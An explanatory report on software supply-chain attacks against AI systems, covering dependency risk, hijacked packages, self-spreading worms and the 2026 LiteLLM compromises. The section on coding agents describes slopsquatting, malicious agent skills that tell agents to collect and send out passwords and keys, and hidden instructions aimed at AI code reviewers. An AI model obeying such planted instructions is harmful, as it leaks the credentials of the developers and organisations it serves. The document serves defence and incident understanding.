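# Supply-chain attacks on the ML platforms, haptic software and cloud services that AI systems use

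## What an AI system depends on and how an attack travels through it

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target through a component, tool or service that the target gets from someone else. For example, an attacker might tamper with a program that a hospital will later install, rather than break into the hospital's network directly. The best-known earlier case is the attack on SolarWinds, an IT-management company. According to *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, intruders reached the company's build server and hid a backdoor in its product, which customers then installed as a routine update.

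Attackers can reach an AI system through many suppliers, because hardly anyone builds one from scratch and each supplier has suppliers of its own. Developers get code libraries from public repositories, trained models from hosting sites and computing power from cloud companies. If the system works through touch, they also use the software that comes with a haptic device, which is hardware that applies forces or vibration to a person and often measures their movement.

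### A hypothetical rehabilitation trainer

A hypothetical product helps people relearn to use a hand after a stroke. The patient wears a haptic glove that measures each finger and pushes back against it, while a program on the clinic's laptop runs the exercises. To assess the patient's grip, the program uses a small model that the developers downloaded from a model hub, a site that hosts trained models and datasets. After each session, a cloud inference service, which is a larger model that another company runs on its own machines, uses the measurements to propose settings for the next session.

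To build the trainer, the developers write some Python and list twenty outside libraries as dependencies, which are outside components that a program needs. Those libraries have their own dependencies, which have more, so the installation ends up with 300 packages. The developers didn't choose the other 280, which are called transitive dependencies because they were installed to meet the needs of other dependencies.

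The packages come from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. According to SLSA's *Terminology*, the glossary of a framework for protecting software integrity, a registry maps a package name to an artifact, a finished file that does not change. The name can point to new artifacts over time. Model files, container images and firmware images are also artifacts. Anyone who can change which artifact a name points to decides what everyone receives the next time they request that package.

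A build pipeline then tests, packages and publishes the trainer automatically. To do so, it needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act as a particular user or service.

The system's components continue to be updated after release. The libraries change, the model's publisher uploads a revision, and the glove's manufacturer issues new firmware and a new driver. CISA warns that outside software exposes an organisation because it often requires elevated privileges on the machine and often communicates with the vendor, which gives an intruder at the vendor an ongoing channel to the customer. Both reasons apply to the glove's driver.

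When a patient uses the trainer, the developers depend on some components that never reach their own machines. The inference company receives the patient's measurements, and its reply affects how hard the glove resists. The developers cannot inspect the company's model and may be unable to keep it at one version. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the accuracy of an earlier model, GPT-4, at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, with no older version for customers to return to. Customers would have had no better view of a hostile change than of this one, which did not come from an attack.

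An attack can enter at any of these points and spread. Suppose a thief gets the password of the person who maintains a small text-formatting library, four steps removed from anything the trainer's developers chose. The thief publishes a new version under the old name. The next build fetches it and runs its code inside the build pipeline, where it can reach the pipeline's credentials. The thief can use those credentials to alter the trainer before the pipeline publishes it, and every clinic that accepts the update installs the altered copy. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI providers, was compromised twice in 2026. In the first attack, the attackers took a similar route, entering through a dependency in its build pipeline. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the second began with compromised GitHub access tokens.

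### Malicious components, honest flaws and breached suppliers

Agencies differ on what the term "supply-chain attack" covers. ENISA (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency, requires at least two attacks, one on a supplier and a second on a customer through that supplier. This excludes lookalike packages, which an attacker uploads to a registry under a name close to a popular one, because the attacker compromises neither an existing package nor the registry. CISA's opening definition is about as narrow, yet its examples include twelve malicious Python libraries from 2018 with names such as "diango", meant to catch programmers looking for "django". NIST, the US standards institute, includes implants that an adversary inserts in software or peripherals before installation, which would cover a haptic glove with altered firmware.

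The wider reading, which counts lookalike libraries as supply-chain attacks, suits the trainer's developers better because a lookalike library runs with the same privileges as a hijacked one. The narrower reading still reflects a real difference in defence, since checking package names carefully stops lookalikes but not a compromised release of the right package.

A malicious component contains something that a person put there to do harm. Developers who discover one have to remove it, work out what its code could reach, and replace every credential within that reach. If a component instead has an accidental flaw, which outsiders may or may not find a way to exploit, the usual remedy is just to install the corrected version soon. One example is Centreon, a monitoring tool. For three years attackers broke into outdated copies that customers had left exposed to the internet, but they never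 compromised the company itself, so ENISA does not count the campaign as a supply-chain attack.

These two remedies conflict. A team that installs every update as soon as it is released fixes flaws quickly, but it also installs malicious releases before anyone has had time to notice them.

In a supplier breach, an intruder gets into the supplier's own systems. The intruder often then plants something in the product. ENISA studied 24 incidents from January 2020 to early July 2021, and in 66% of them attackers targeted the supplier's code to reach its customers. But a breach can also harm customers without any malicious component. Someone who breaks into the trainer's inference company can read the patients' data on that company's systems, and the trainer's developers could check every file they install and find no trace of the breach. The intruder can also use the supplier's existing connection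 into a customer's network. CISA calls this a trusted relationship attack and distinguishes it from software supply-chain attacks.

### Why the number of components matters

Let *p* be the chance that any one component suffers a compromise in a given year, and *n* the number of components. If the components fail independently of each other, each escapes with probability 1 − *p* and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

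1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the trainer, *n* is 300. Suppose *p* is 0.0005, an illustrative value, not a measured one. Then 0.9995^300 is about 0.86, so the chance of at least one compromised package is about 14%, even though the chance for each package is only 1 in 2,000. When *np* is small, the overall chance is close to *np* (here 15%), so halving the number of packages reduces it about as much as halving the risk in each. Either change lowers it to about 7%.

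Real systems can be far larger. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use that together cover every stage of an AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code. For each line in the 48 projects, nearly four more come in through transitive dependencies. With 11,508 packages and the same *p*, the formula gives a result above 99%, which is as much a reason to doubt the formula as the software. Nobody knows *p*, and it surely differs between a well-guarded framework and an abandoned utility. A compromise also harms a particular user only if that user fetches the bad version while it is available.

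The assumption of independence is even weaker, because packages share maintainers, hosts and publishing tools. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, concluded that one misbehaving maintainer, such as someone whose account has been hijacked, could do damage on a very large scale. *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2022) made a similar point about Rust, where key individuals maintain several libraries in the same dependency chain. Adebayo (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a single flaw in npm's publishing system exposed more than 1,500 packages.

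The formula gives the chance that at least one package is compromised, but not how many are compromised together, which depends on shared causes. Suppose that all 300 of the trainer's packages pass through one publishing service, which has a 1% chance of compromise in the year on top of the packages' separate risks. The chance of at least one bad package is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.86), or about 15%, hardly more than before. When failures are independent, more than nine in ten of the years with a compromise involve exactly one package. When the shared service fails, all 300 are suspect at once, along with everyone else's packages that pass through it, and the developers have no clean alternative. If each package's entire 0.0005 annual risk came from a single shared cause, a compromise would occur only once in 2,000 years on average, but it would affect every package at once.

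Attackers also choose their targets, so compromises are not random failures. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) models the effects of better or worse maintenance across 718,750 PyPI packages and traces about 80% of the total impact to around 700 of them (0.1%). It does not model compromises, so it shows where dependence is concentrated, but not where attackers will strike. Still, an attacker has reason to put much more effort into compromising a package with that much reach than one picked at random.

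### What AI adds

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) divide the AI supply chain into four layers: software that gathers data, software that trains models, software that puts models to use, and a common base of containers, build systems and monitoring tools beneath the other three. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, divides it into five, the lowest of which is hardware. The trainer has something in all five layers.

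| Layer | What belongs to it | In the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, edge devices, embedded firmware | The glove and its firmware; the processors behind the cloud service |
| Compute infrastructure | Cloud or local machines, build pipelines | Rented servers; the developers' pipeline |
| AI core | Data, algorithms, models | The grip model and the recordings behind it |
| Deployment | Containers, model-serving software, monitoring | The packaged program on clinic laptops |
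| Integration and user interface | Plug-ins, connectors, screens | The link to the inference service; the glove's developer kit; the therapist's display |

Plexal and the Oxford centre also identify "grey zones", where it is unclear who controls a part or is responsible for it. These include pre-trained models, models offered as a cloud service and small devices that seldom receive security fixes. The trainer could have all three. In their survey, 78% of respondents said their organisation had a limited or partial view of its own AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, too few for a reliable estimate for industry.

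Much of the table would also apply to an ordinary program, but the model file is different. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and container images, from trained artifacts, such as model weights. An engineer can infer what a script does by reading it, but cannot infer a model's behaviour by inspecting its learned parameters. For some ordinary software, an outsider can also recompile the source, compare the result with the published file bit by bit, and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering. This check does not work for model weights, because two untampered runs of the same training procedure produce different weights due to details such as the order in which the processors schedule their work.

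A hash, the short fingerprint of a file, will still show whether someone has changed the grip model since its publisher released it, but not whether the publisher's training run was clean. The files around the weights also matter. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behavior without changing the base weights, and a model's repository can include code that runs when someone loads the model.

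Models can also be derived from other models, often from several. A distilled model learns to imitate a larger one, so it depends on that model and on the data used in the imitation. A merged model combines the parameters of several others. SLSA represents ordinary software as a graph in which one artifact can have many inputs, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the contrast with models when they describe ordinary software's derivations as single-parent. The firmer difference is that a package manager works from a declared list of dependencies, whereas existing model registries and experiment trackers record a model's ancestry only in part.

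Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the gap with a case from December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list them automatically.

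Some models' lines of descent can be traced. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on the Hugging Face hub that a security database had flagged as unsafe, and searched for them in public code, software packages, descendants and running applications. About 22% of the flagged models appeared in at least one open-source project. The search also found 419 fine-tuned descendants, which are models trained further for a narrower task, along with 185 packages and over 1,200 deployed applications. One sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 descendants, only some of which inherited the unsafe file format. These figures measure exposure, since neither a flag nor a mention in code shows that an attack took place. The trainer's developers could be using one of the descendants as their grip model without knowing it, because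 it could have a different name and come from a publisher they have no reason to doubt.

The last addition is that AI projects often gather credentials and data in one place. Build pipelines hold powerful credentials in any software company, but in an AI project, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a single pipeline may build the container images, publish the Python packages, export the models and deploy them. AI gateways such as LiteLLM hold the keys to several AI providers in one program. Data also accumulates, because developers often log a running system's inputs and outputs and use those logs for training. An attacker inside the trainer's pipeline could find the key to the inference service and the means to send an update to every clinic. If the developers also keep session recordings there to retrain the grip model, the attacker would have the patients' movement data as well.

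## Malicious and hijacked software packages

Installing a package usually means running code that a stranger wrote, often on a machine that holds credentials for other systems. Attackers who want those credentials can get their own code into a package registry in several ways, which differ in what the attacker needs beforehand and what a developer could notice.

### Lookalike names and hijacked accounts

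An attacker needs only a registry account and a name close to a popular one to upload a lookalike package. If one of the trainer's developers mistypes a name and gets the fake, the installation still succeeds, and the program also works if the attacker copied the real library into the fake. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes npm packages that imitated claude-code, a coding agent, and supports-color, a small utility. The fakes stole credentials, could copy themselves into other packages, and tampered with the AI tools on the victim's machine.

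Hijacking a maintainer's account takes more work than publishing a new malicious package, because the attacker has to steal a login or trick the maintainer. But the package's existing users then see only what looks like an ordinary update.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links four npm compromises to one group: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026. For the last three, the group deceived a trusted maintainer and published a malicious update. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. AWS also cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the debug and chalk compromise affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, but does not explain what counts as affected.

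Other researchers had already attributed the axios attack to North Korea. AWS attributed the other three attacks to North Korea as well, with medium confidence, based on reused code, similar methods and the servers that controlled the malware. Few people downloaded the malicious typo-crypto, and AWS thinks the group was using it to practise.

Some attackers build trust in their own packages instead of hijacking trusted ones. AWS has seen them publish a useful package, fix its bugs for weeks or months while other projects come to depend on it, and then add malicious code. A package's good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

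### Dependency confusion and torchtriton

Dependency confusion exploits installers that look for packages in more than one place. The attacker needs the name of a package that the target gets from a private or specialised store and that nobody has registered on the public registry. The attacker registers a package under that name on the public registry, and the installer may then fetch it instead of the intended one. The victim has typed everything correctly and sees the expected name.

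The best-known AI case began on 25 December 2022. PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks, publishes an experimental "nightly" version alongside its stable releases. The nightly version for Linux required a package called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. The PyPI package took precedence, so people who installed the nightly version with pip, Python's standard installer, received the fake torchtriton along with the genuine PyTorch (PyTorch, 2022).

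The package contained a malicious program that ran when other code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, where developers often keep keys. It also read the folder of SSH keys, used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, skipping files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent all of this data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses.

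PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. The project withdrew the affected nightly versions, renamed its dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. The stable releases were not affected. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Victims could not verify this, so it was prudent for them to replace their keys anyway.

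### Ultralytics: a poisoned build and a forgotten token

A project's pipeline often uses a token to publish releases, and anyone who steals it can upload a release directly to the registry. Users see an ordinary update, though anyone who compares it with the project's public source code will find no matching change.

An attacker can instead corrupt something the pipeline uses to build the package, such as a tool or a stored file, which leaves the source code looking clean. The attacker needs no publishing token, because the project's own pipeline publishes the malicious release.

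Ultralytics, a computer-vision library with almost 60 million downloads, suffered both attacks in December 2024. Its pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, which runs build steps automatically. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project, and normally it has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. But a flaw in one of Ultralytics' automated steps let an outsider's proposal inject commands into the pipeline. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) notes that someone had already reported this flaw.

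The attacker used it to alter the build cache, files that the pipeline keeps between runs to save time. When the project next built a release, the pipeline used the altered files and published version 8.3.41 with code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. Users noticed their processors running at 100%, which a program that quietly copied a few keys would not have caused. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) recounts that others saw that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub.

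The malicious version stayed up for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Three and a half hours after its removal, the pipeline published 8.3.42, which was also infected and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI. Ultralytics had already adopted trusted publishing, in which the pipeline gets a short-lived credential for each release, but an old token still worked and the pipeline had access to it.

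PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators distinguished the two rounds of malicious releases. Records showed that the first round came from the project's pipeline, which narrowed the search to the source code and the build. The later releases had no such records and matched no activity in the source repository, which suggested that the attacker had used a stolen token.

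### When the malicious code runs

Malicious code in a package can run during installation, when a program imports the package, or whenever Python starts, and each case requires different checks.

| When the code runs | What triggers it | Checks that miss it | Checks that can catch or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The installer runs a script supplied with the package | Testing the finished application, since the theft has already happened | Turning off installation scripts; watching a trial installation in an isolated machine |
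| Import | A program loads the library | Turning off installation scripts; a trial installation that never loads the library | Loading and using the library in an isolated machine; reading its start-up code |
| Interpreter start | Any Python program starts in the same environment | The checks that miss import-time code, and searching the application for uses of the package | Inspecting every file that the package installs; starting Python in an isolated machine after installation |

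The last of these relies on configuration files whose names end in ".pth". Python reads them from its packages folder each time it starts and executes any line that begins with "import". A malicious .pth file, such as the one in a compromised LiteLLM release, can therefore run even if no program uses the package it came with.

Attackers can also make the code wait for a more specific trigger. The malicious file in typo-crypto ran only when it received an input that began with a particular number, so installing and loading the package would not have exposed it. AWS describes malware that first checks for signs of a real developer's computer, such as a plausible username and file history. Other attackers split the malicious function among several packages that each look harmless.

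Some packages contain no malicious code but fetch instructions from a server the attacker controls. The attacker can later change those instructions and make every installed copy malicious without publishing a new version. Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version, does not prevent this, because the installed file never changes.

### Packages that spread themselves

A worm is malicious software that spreads on its own. Package registries suit worms because one token may grant permission to publish many packages. When an infected package runs on a maintainer's machine, it searches files and environment variables for publishing tokens. It then adds a copy of itself to the packages those tokens can publish, raises their version numbers and uploads them. Some of the people who install the new versions maintain packages themselves, so the cycle repeats. The infection keeps growing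 as long as each infected package infects more than one other, on average, before someone removes it.

CanisterWorm, an npm worm of March 2026, shows how the different routes combine. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) listed 47 infected packages in an early count, 44 of them from two publishers. The worm appeared less than a day after attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many build pipelines run, and Eriksen attributed both attacks to a group called TeamPCP. StepSecurity found that the worm spread with stolen npm tokens and ran through an installation script, so installing an infected package was enough to run it.

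### Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026

The largest of these attacks to reach well-known AI companies began on 11 May 2026. Researchers called it Mini Shai-Hulud, after an npm worm from 2025. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted over 170 affected packages on npm and two on PyPI, with 404 malicious versions in all. The attackers published the npm versions within five hours. The affected npm packages included 65 from the automation company UiPath and 42 from TanStack, a set of web-development tools. The two PyPI packages were mistralai, the official Python library for Mistral AI's models, and guardrails-ai, which developers use to check model output.

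The attack on TanStack resembled the one on Ultralytics. According to Rapid7, the attacker exploited a build step that gave too many permissions to code changes proposed by outsiders, then poisoned the build cache. When the pipeline ran, the attacker's code read the short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions in about six minutes. npm accepted them through TanStack's trusted-publishing setup. The method Rapid7 describes did not require stolen npm tokens, although SafeDep had initially inferred that the attackers held some.

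SafeDep found that the attackers added one optional dependency and left TanStack's installation scripts unchanged. The dependency pointed to malicious code inside TanStack's own GitHub repository, and npm ran that code when it fetched the dependency. A reviewer who looked only for changed scripts or unfamiliar web addresses would have missed it.

The worm reached Mistral a few hours later. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says that a developer's infected device was involved and that the company's infrastructure was unaffected. The attackers published nine malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages, but none worked, because the installation script looked for a file that did not exist. SafeDep traced the mistake to a filename left over from the TanStack version.

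The malicious Python release, mistralai 2.4.6, downloaded and ran a program that stole credentials when it was imported on Linux. The release stayed on PyPI for about three hours. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the public source repository had no version 2.4.6 and no record of the pipeline building it, so the upload had bypassed Mistral's usual trusted publishing. A user could have seen that something was wrong by comparing the release with the repository, without reading any code.

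LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that this attack did not affect LiteLLM because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never imports Mistral's library. It also reports that, on machines in certain regions, the malware had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

OpenAI was affected because it used TanStack. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of access to user data or changes to its software. The company still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine and asked Mac users to update by 12 June. The monitoring company Grafana Labs, another victim, brought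 in investigators from Mandiant, who found no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

Removing the infected package did not always end the infection. SafeDep found that the worm used stolen GitHub tokens to add configuration files for the code editor VS Code and the coding agent Claude Code to the victim's projects. A colleague who later opened one of these projects in either program could trigger the malware without installing an infected package.

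### Worms from August to October 2026

The attacks continued through the summer and autumn. In August, a worm called ChainDrop hit more than 400 npm packages with a combined two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than three times as many packages. Install counts include every version of a package, so they show how widely it is used, not how many users received the worm.

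Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in early September, a worm researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases.

On 23 September researchers found a worm called sckit on npm and PyPI, in packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the attacker added code to MemTensor's release pipelines that extracted their publishing tokens. Three versions of an npm plug-in and one version of the Python package MemoryOS were malicious. Two clean versions of the plug-in came out between the malicious ones, so a user who checked a clean version could still have received the worm with the next update.

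The plug-in launched the worm when the agent software started and each time the agent retrieved a memory. During retrieval, the plug-in also passed the user's prompt to the malicious program. The Python package launched the worm when it was imported. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that turning off installation scripts therefore stopped neither.

The worm could republish itself on both registries and searched for keys to Hugging Face and cloud services. But by 28 September, Antipov reports, researchers had confirmed infections only in MemTensor's two packages and had found no sign that the worm had spread further. Its confirmed effect was far smaller than Mini Shai-Hulud's, although the two had similar abilities. In October another Shai-Hulud worm appeared in version 0.5.144 of the npm package tensorlake, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake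 npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

### When a coding agent chooses the package

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software, often choose and install packages themselves. Sometimes the underlying model recommends a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker who has registered the invented name can supply malware. AWS calls this attack slopsquatting. The invented name may look nothing like that of a real package, so a check for misspelled package names would not catch it.

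*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages in them against lists of existing packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared in all ten repetitions. An attacker could therefore find names worth registering by asking a model common programming questions.

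Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different. The figures also do not measure infections, which occur only if an attacker has registered the name and a person or agent installs the package. AWS describes slopsquatting as an emerging technique and gives no count of victims.

Agents also install "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular tasks. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs had found on skills.sh, a public registry of skills. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had many installs. They then added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and keys and send them to the attackers. Because the attack consists of instructions to the agent, a scanner that looks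 only for known malicious programs could miss it.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That number counts installs, not people, and some users may have removed the skills before they became harmful. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, but these counts do not measure what share of all skills is malicious. Vercel, which owns the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users still had to delete their own copies.

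A developer might ask another AI system to review each package or skill before the agent installs it. AWS expects attackers to respond by hiding instructions in comments or documentation, telling the reviewer to approve the code or skip a file. An AI reviewer might obey instructions that a human might see as a clear warning sign.

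## How LiteLLM was compromised twice in 2026

Most of the attackers described so far wanted credentials, and an AI gateway such as LiteLLM holds many credentials in one place. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to more than 100 AI services in a single format. Developers can install it as a Python library, or an organisation can run it as a proxy, a shared server that forwards every team's requests and tracks their cost.

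The proxy needs a working key for each provider. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the October attack, explains that the proxy keeps these keys in a database. Someone who breaks into one LiteLLM server therefore gets the keys to every AI account behind it. Staff don't need to handle the provider keys. According to the security vendor Penligent, the proxy issues its own "virtual keys", which an administrator controls with a master key. This keeps provider keys off employees' laptops but makes the proxy more valuable to a thief. Penligent adds, citing Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, that an intruder may also be able to read the prompts and replies that pass through.

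If the rehabilitation trainer's developers hired a second inference company and routed requests to both through LiteLLM, an intruder on the LiteLLM server could run up bills with both companies and read patients' measurements sent to either.

LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before the March attack, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). Some users have it only because another package depends on it. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, names DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the tools that could bring in a malicious version.

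### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with the security scanner Trivy. On 19 March TeamPCP, the group linked to CanisterWorm, used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. The group also tampered with Trivy's GitHub Action, an add-on that runs the scanner in a pipeline. Projects select a version of the Action by its tag, a label that its owner can point at different code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group redirected 75 of the 76 tags to malicious code, so a project that had fixed the Action at one tag could still have received the malicious code.

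According to Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised*, the tampering with Trivy lasted about three hours. On 23 March, attackers also tampered with all 35 tags of the GitHub Action for KICS, another scanner. On 26 March, CISA added the Trivy compromise to its catalogue of flaws under active attack, SOCRadar reports.

LiteLLM's own pipeline ran Trivy. In a written version of a meeting with users, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three factors that turned a bad scanner into a bad LiteLLM release:

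- **A shared environment.** Every step of the pipeline ran in one environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service, so a compromised step could reach credentials meant for another.
- **Static credentials.** The keys for publishing to PyPI and the container registries sat in environment variables and stayed valid for a long time.
- **An unpinned scanner.** The pipeline did not fix Trivy to a known version, and it ran the malicious one.

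The attackers relied on all three weaknesses. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to an earlier file by its hash, the pipeline would not have run the malicious version. Running the scan in a separate environment would have kept the publishing keys out of Trivy's reach. A key that expired within minutes would have been harder to exploit, though not impossible, as the TanStack attack showed in May.

On 24 March, TeamPCP used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to the security company Integrity360. Dholakia and Jaff confirmed that nobody had added malicious code to the main branch of the source code.

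Both versions ran malicious code when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, so its malware ran whenever Python started. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, and keys for AI providers. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers together.

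The .pth file led to the attack's discovery. When the file ran, it started another Python process, which ran the file again and started another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says this used up all the memory on the machine of a developer named McMahon, who traced the problem to the LiteLLM package he had just installed. He published his findings on the site of FutureSearch, an AI company. Version 1.82.7 had no such file and would not have crashed his machine this way. FutureSearch did not warn that 1.82.7 was also malicious until 12:30 UTC, when it updated *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

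The attackers also tried to disrupt the response. Integrity360 reports that they flooded the public GitHub discussion with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".

### How long the March versions were available

Dholakia and Jaff wrote that the two versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Future AGI puts the quarantine at about 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload. But *LITELLM BACKDOOR*, an independent write-up, puts it at 13:25, 2 hours and 46 minutes after the first upload.

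The two quarantine times differ by exactly two hours, so one of them may be a time-zone mistake. The later time fits the order of events better. FutureSearch says it was the first to report the malware to PyPI, and Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48. The earlier time would mean that PyPI quarantined the package 23 minutes before FutureSearch found the malware. Unless Integrity360's time is also wrong, the malicious versions were available for nearly three hours.

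The difference in time affects how many people could have installed the compromised versions. At 95 million downloads a month, PyPI would serve about 100,000 copies of LiteLLM in 46 minutes and about 365,000 in 2 hours and 46 minutes. Both totals include older, safe versions.

An organisation searching its records should use the longer window in any case, since missing a stolen key could be far worse than replacing one unnecessarily. Even that window may be too short, because SOCRadar reports that an analysis published in August found that exposure had begun before the first PyPI upload.

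### Victims of the March attack

GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advised everyone who had installed and run the malicious versions to assume their credentials had leaked. Far fewer organisations have publicly confirmed harm. The best known is Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models and confirmed a security incident linked to the LiteLLM compromise.

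G DATA (2026), a German security company, wrote in August that a report by CloudSEK had only then made clear which companies the attack had affected. G DATA also warned that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials. A company broken into months later may not connect the break-in with a package one of its machines installed in March.

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

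### The first round of hardening

In the three days after the attack, LiteLLM replaced its publishing keys and maintainer accounts, deleted about 6,000 open code branches and paused new releases. It hired Mandiant to investigate. Another security company, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering.

On 30 March LiteLLM published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments. LiteLLM said the pipeline also had stronger security gates and a clearer separation between testing and release. The company moved releases into a dedicated repository and adopted trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials. It also began signing its container images so that users could check that the images came from LiteLLM.

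In *May Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer announced that the company had started paying outsiders to report flaws. By August, it had a new director of security and had shipped 79 security fixes in a month, according to their *August Townhall Updates*.

In March, a malicious tool inside LiteLLM's pipeline found a permanent publishing key. Much of the new pipeline addressed that weakness, but in October the attackers started with administrator access on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code and release settings.

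### October: a key published in May

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, the company's tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but did not revoke the master key. Wang (2026) gives this account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. Overwriting a commit does not remove copies that others have already made, and the key still gave access to the platform.

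The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had used one that belonged to an owner of its whole GitHub organisation and had no narrower limits. A separate account with permission to propose changes to a few repositories would have been a sensible choice. An owner's token also works without a further two-factor check, even for sensitive changes to the organisation.

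On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. That evening, the attacker added commits to throwaway branches of internal repositories. The commits made LiteLLM's build system run commands that sent out the secrets it could access, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes.

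The Korean account, written during the investigation, said the company believed the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. LiteLLM replaced that explanation in its report of 23 October.

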